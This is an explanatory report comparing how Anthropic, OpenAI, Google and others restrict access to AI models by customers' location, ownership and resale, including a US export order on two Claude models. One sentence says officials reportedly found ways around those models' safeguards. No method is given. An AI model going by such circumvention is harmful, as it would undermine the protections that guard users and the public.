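| Cause | When | Whose choice it could change |
|---|---|---|
| American chatbots unavailable in China | Before 2025 | Users in China |
| Lower prices | Throughout | Anyone paying for AI |
| Open-weight Chinese models | Before September 2025 | Anyone able to run a model or rent one |
| Chinese state policy | Before and after the rule | Mainly Chinese companies |
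| Anthropic's ownership rule | From September 2025 | Mainly Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Customers in all countries |

The case against the rule is weaker because Chinese companies had reasons to build their own models before it. RTÉ noted in the week of the announcement that the absence of ChatGPT and similar products had already spurred companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to do so. Liang and Hu's best examples of Chinese success were Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, which they said had outperformed comparable Google and Meta models in July 2025. All three existed before the rule, and so did Qoder, which Alibaba launched that August.

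Independently of Anthropic's bar, Chinese state policy has also pushed companies towards Chinese technology, even when Americans were willing to sell. Tom's Hardware reported that Washington cleared about ten Chinese firms in 2026 to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but that Beijing discouraged them from buying. ETO noted in May that China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a financing round for DeepSeek, which would be its first public investment in a Chinese developer of language models.

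Chinese models have continued to improve since September 2025. According to CSET, Moonshot claimed world-class results on several benchmarks when it released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. American officials say Moonshot built the model by distilling leading American ones. If they are right, the improvement counts against the objection that losing access helps Chinese developers, because Moonshot would have benefited from having access. WIRED still found that independent tests placed Chinese models behind Claude in coding, where demand for Claude is strongest.

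Alibaba's ban is the best evidence for the objection, since it moved programmers who liked Claude Code towards a Chinese tool. But Anthropic's older location rule had already forced developers in China to use proxies and resellers. Anthropic added the marker to catch resellers and distillation, and could easily have done so without an ownership rule. The ownership rule did, however, take away access that Chinese-owned offices abroad had been entitled to. Managers there now have to wonder whether other American suppliers will do the same, and may choose a Chinese model to be safe, even if it is worse.

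## Whether other AI developers followed

When Anthropic announced the ownership rule, the lawyer Nicholas Cook told AFP that people would ask whether other developers should do the same. Fifteen months later, in December 2026, none of Anthropic's main American competitors was known to have done so. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they sell to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups. OpenAI added a restriction in November 2026, but it applies to companies that pass its models on to others, regardless of who owns those companies.

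### What the other contracts restrict

| Company | Location | Company ownership | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed countries only, since 2023 | Barred if majority-owned or controlled from an unsupported region, since September 2025 | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI | Listed countries only, since March 2023 or earlier; API traffic from elsewhere blocked since July 2024 | No rule | Resale of accounts barred since August 2023 or earlier; routers need approval since 20 November 2026 |
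| Google | Only where it offers the service, which includes Singapore and Hong Kong | No rule as of July 2026 | Cloud customers need permission |
| Microsoft | Wherever export law allows | None known | Through authorised partners |
| Amazon | Wherever export law allows | Only owners under sanctions or similar restrictions | Through authorised partners |
| Meta (Llama models) | Some models closed to companies based in the EU, since September 2024 | None, but the largest groups need a separate licence, since July 2023 | Anyone may pass the models on under Meta's licence |
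| xAI | Not established | None known | Not established |

The entries for Microsoft and Amazon come from general cloud contracts that are older than today's AI models. Microsoft's export clause, quoted in the *Provision record* of ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, requires customers to obey export laws, including "restrictions on destinations, end users, and end use". OpenAI's *Business terms* similarly forbid use for the benefit of an embargoed country or anyone trade law restricts dealing with. ConductAtlas recorded that by August 2026 OpenAI made customers solely responsible for complying with those laws. Such clauses make breaking the law a breach of contract too, but they do not bar anyone the law allows, so the Shenzhen robot maker's subsidiary in Singapore can honestly accept all of them.

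Amazon's contract comes closest to Anthropic's rule on ownership. For years its standard cloud agreement has required customers to declare that nobody who owns or controls them is under sanctions or on a government list of restricted parties. The robot maker is not on any such list, so its subsidiary could sign the agreement too.

Anthropic's ownership rule also covers Claude bought through Amazon and Microsoft, so models in the same cloud catalogue can have different access rules. For example, a Chinese-owned company in Dublin is not allowed to use Claude on Microsoft's cloud, but Microsoft has no known ownership rule that would stop the company from using an OpenAI model there.

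Since 2024 Meta has not licensed its open-weight Llama models that handle images as well as text to companies whose principal place of business is in the European Union, a restriction it adopted because of European regulation. Since 2023 it has also required a separate licence for any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Meta counts the users of affiliated companies too, so a small Tencent subsidiary would probably need a separate licence, as would a subsidiary of an American group of that size.

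Meta cannot enforce much of Llama's licence once someone has downloaded a model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model, even though the licence prohibited military use. A rule based on company ownership would have been hard to enforce for the same reason.

### OpenAI's 2024 block on traffic from China

OpenAI's March 2023 terms already allowed use "only in geographies currently supported by OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2023). China was not one of them, but developers there could still reach the API with little difficulty. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed some of them to say that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July.

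PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools* linked OpenAI's reported move to pressure from Washington on technology companies to cut off Chinese access to AI products. A week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI and Google were screening staff and job applicants more strictly because of concerns about Chinese espionage.

OpenAI's 2024 block enforced an existing rule by checking where requests came from, and did not change who was eligible. A ByteDance office in Singapore could still use OpenAI's models. So could some customers in China, because Microsoft, which sells the models through its own cloud, said its offer to Chinese customers had not changed. The block therefore still allowed access by Chinese-controlled companies operating abroad, which Anthropic's terms prohibited a year later.

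OpenAI lists only the countries it supports. It tells API customers that anywhere else is unsupported and that they can lose their accounts for "accessing or offering access" from there. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, anyone who pays with a card from an unsupported country will also lose access, and people who have used a device in an unsupported place may still see an error after they return home.

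OpenAI's list of supported countries differs from Anthropic's. For example, it includes Afghanistan, which Sputnik counted among the places missing from Anthropic's list. If OpenAI copied the wording of Anthropic's ownership rule, an Afghan-owned trading company in Dubai would be eligible for ChatGPT but not for Claude.

### Selling to Chinese groups in Singapore

In July 2026 the Financial Times asked OpenAI and Google about Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Both developers confirmed that they supplied the three groups' Singapore subsidiaries. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said it accepts certain companies with Chinese owners where it can apply its safeguards and monitor customers. It told the Financial Times that "nationality alone" should not determine who gets access.

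Anthropic's rule depends on who controls a company, so a Chinese citizen who works for a German-owned firm in Munich is eligible. An objection to banning Chinese people is reasonable, but it does not quite apply to this rule. The disagreement is over whether a developer should refuse a company because of what its parent might make it do, or wait for signs that the company has done something wrong.

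OpenAI took the second approach with Alibaba. In June 2026, the same month Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation before the Senate committee, OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of the same thing, and reported them to the US government. Under this approach, a Tencent-owned game studio can keep its account as long as it only makes games. The drawback is that OpenAI may not notice distillation until the other company has collected a great many answers.

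Google also relies on its terms of use, which forbid distillation. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups on the Pentagon's blacklist*, Google told the Financial Times that geographic limits alone cannot stop capable users from getting around them. Anthropic could cite this as a reason to look at ownership as well, although a lab that can disguise its location can usually disguise its owner.

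### OpenAI's rule for routers

OpenAI announced its newest restriction on 21 October 2026, effective 20 November. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly, to first get OpenAI's review and approval. OpenAI gave model routers and AI gateways as examples, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

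A company does not need approval just because it builds an OpenAI model into its own product. A Berlin firm that sells a tax program using GPT to explain official forms, for example, is exempt. If the firm also starts selling its customers a key that lets them send GPT any request, it becomes an intermediary and must apply.

OpenAI had restricted resale long before this. Its March 2023 terms barred customers from selling or transferring API keys without its consent. By August of that year, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) also barred them from reselling or leasing access to their accounts, and OpenAI (2025) kept that ban in its services agreement. A router that had no agreement with OpenAI was probably already in breach. The new part is a procedure for getting permission, with conditions attached. In its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), OpenAI described its restrictions on training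 rival models as a clarification of existing rules but did not describe the approval requirement that way.

An approved intermediary has to maintain safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) interpreted the last duty to mean that a user banned on one router must not be able to move to another. It also described Safety ID, an identifier that a router can attach to each customer's requests so that OpenAI can tell customers apart without learning who they are. If a router's customers share one key and have no such identifier, OpenAI cannot cut off one of them without cutting off all of them.

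The conditions are awkward for b.ai, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026 to sell access to GPT, Claude, Gemini and Chinese models through a single key. It had more than two million users by early July. Customers log in with a blockchain account and can pay anonymously. Huxiu concluded that b.ai would have to change substantially or give up GPT. That may overstate the conflict, because Safety ID does not require a name, but misuse is harder to investigate when a banned customer can return a minute later with a new blockchain account.

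Huxiu compared the rule to the amnesty in the classic novel *Water Margin*, in which the imperial court pardons a band of outlaws and then sends them to fight other rebels. Huxiu argued that OpenAI could easily wipe out the unauthorised resellers but prefers to keep them because they serve customers it cannot reach and can watch for distillation on its behalf. This is partly plausible, since OpenAI does delegate some supervision to the routers it approves. Huxiu is also probably right that approval will favour large, established services such as OpenRouter.

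The claim that OpenAI could easily wipe out the rest is doubtful. Anthropic has closed millions of accounts, but the resale trade has survived. Sellers who depend on stolen or shared accounts are unlikely to apply for approval.

### Resale and ownership compared

A resale rule restricts what customers do with their access, while an ownership rule restricts access according to who controls the customer. If ByteDance's London office bought API access for its own programmers, OpenAI's approval rule for resale would not apply, but Anthropic's ownership rule would bar the purchase. If a Texan-owned company in Austin ran a router and sold access to anyone, including programmers in Shenzhen, OpenAI's rule would apply. Anthropic's ownership rule would not, because nobody in an unsupported region owns the company, so Anthropic would have to rely on its location and resale rules to stop the sales.

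The two rules could treat EasyRouter differently. Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the Beijing company Cheetah Mobile, launched the router on the same day as b.ai. It offers more than 40 models, including GPT and Claude, and Fu says it gets them through official channels. Huxiu considered it the kind of company that could apply to OpenAI for approval. If Cheetah Mobile owns the router, Anthropic's rule makes it ineligible for Claude, however carefully it supervises its customers.

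OpenAI could also learn about a router's customers, which Anthropic can't do by checking who owns the router. An approved router has to investigate its customers, and it has payment records and internet addresses that the developer never sees. But OpenAI's published policy doesn't require a router to find out who owns its customers. The robot maker's Singapore subsidiary could use GPT through an approved router without breaking this rule, just as it could buy directly from OpenAI.

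Neither rule does much about transfer stations, which already break both companies' terms. The developer still has to find them.

### The claims to be first and only

In September 2025 Cook told AFP that this was the first time a major American AI company had imposed "a formal, public prohibition of this kind". Whether he was right depends on what "of this kind" means. OpenAI had publicly excluded China earlier, but by location. Amazon's contract mentioned owners, but only those whom governments had already restricted. Meta's refusal to provide some models to companies based in the European Union is probably the nearest precedent, since a European company was ineligible even if its programmers worked in Texas. But Meta's condition depended on the company's own principal place of business, so an American subsidiary of a French group could still use the models.

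Anthropic went further by refusing companies in supported countries because of where their owners are. No major American developer is known to have announced such a rule before, so Cook's claim holds in that sense. He qualified it with the words "formal" and "public", and some suppliers may well have turned customers away without announcing a policy.

Anthropic made a broader claim in July 2026, calling itself "the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to PRC-controlled companies", including their subsidiaries abroad, in a statement that The News International quoted. Amodei had said much the same in 2025. Within about a week, OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's closest competitors, both confirmed their sales in Singapore. This is evidence for the claim, since neither had any obvious reason to admit to such sales if it had banned them.

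The word "restricts" is a little too strong, though. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it serves "certain companies" with Chinese owners, which suggests that it refuses others, and it had just suspended the users linked to Alibaba. OpenAI thus restricts some sales to Chinese-controlled companies abroad, but case by case and without a published ownership test. Anthropic's statement is accurate if "restricts" means applying a general rule.

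In that sense, the claim probably still held in early December 2026. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, whose November policies contain no ownership test. On 11 November, EconoTimes compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's new rules and described ownership as a condition only in Anthropic's. For Google, the latest direct evidence is its July statement. Meta and xAI are not known to have adopted a similar rule, but a contract change can go unnoticed for months. Russian news outlets, for example, reported Anthropic's rule as new when it was 14 months old.

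Anthropic's claim to be the only company with such a rule does not mean that it is the only one to keep Chinese groups out. It made the claim in response to the report that Ant and ByteDance staff were still using Claude.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The strictest limit on access to Claude came from the US government. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Chow described the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Fortune that no government had previously ordered a developer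 to restrict a particular model by nationality.

The ownership rule is a term in Anthropic's contract with its customers, but the order was an export control, and a company that defies one risks heavy fines and criminal prosecution. That helps to explain why Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same evening, which is much further than it has ever gone to enforce its own rule.

The order was narrower than the rule in that it covered only two Claude models. An engineer at Ant in Hangzhou who used an older model that weekend was breaking Anthropic's terms but not the order. But it was far broader in whom it covered, because it applied to foreigners of every nationality. A nurse in Manchester lost her right to use Fable 5, although Britain is an American ally and nobody in China controls her.

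The two also had different targets, since the order depended on a person's nationality and Anthropic's rule depends mainly on who controls a company. An American in ByteDance's Los Angeles office was barred from using Claude at work under the ownership rule but was not a foreign national under the order. A Chinese citizen at a German-owned company in Munich was a foreign national under the order but was not barred by the ownership rule. Even if Anthropic had found every hidden Chinese parent company and enforced its ownership rule perfectly, it would still have been far from complying with the order.

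Washington relaxed the restriction in stages. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, the administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model to a small group of trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026). OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar way that day, at the administration's request. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In the two limited releases, the government chose who could use the models, which is much closer to a licensing system than to Anthropic's fixed ownership test, under which companies cannot apply for an exception.

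### Proposals for compulsory checks

When the Financial Times reported on the Singapore sales in July 2026, American rules limited access to a few of the most advanced models, including GPT-5.6, but did not generally bar AI companies from serving Chinese-owned customers. Requiring companies to check customers' ownership would take a new law or rule.

The Commerce Department already applies a test much like Anthropic's to hardware. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company in most countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the department has not put the parent on a list. The United States therefore treats a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese for these exports. The rule covers shipping chips, but it does not stop the subsidiary from renting time on them in someone else's data centre.

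The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control the use of restricted technology over the internet as well as its physical export. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024 and another in January 2026. The bill would not itself require companies to investigate who owns their customers. Its supporters were mainly concerned with chips, and the department could apply it to a model like Claude only if it first decided to control that model.

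A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 came closer to a compulsory ownership check. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers training certain powerful AI models. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule.

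That proposal would have supplied information that Anthropic lacks. Amazon would have known who was behind the robot maker's subsidiary, instead of only its name, website and industry. But the rule covered services on which customers can run software of their choice, such as rented servers, so it probably would not have covered an API that only answers requests. It also mostly required providers to identify customers, and a Chinese owner would not have been a reason to refuse service.

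Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants a stricter law. He argues that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced American models, regardless of where they log in. Anthropic has also lobbied for broader export controls on AI software. It has a commercial interest in them, since a law that applied to every developer would prevent OpenAI and Google from serving the customers Anthropic turns away.

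Such a law would have to settle questions that Anthropic can decide for itself, such as how to count indirect stakes and whether a 50% partner with a veto has control. It would probably also need a way to apply for exceptions, and it would work only if it covered every developer with a comparable model. A Chinese-owned game studio in Los Angeles that loses access to Claude now can switch to GPT immediately. Under McGuire's proposal it would lose both, and the strongest models still available to it might be Chinese.
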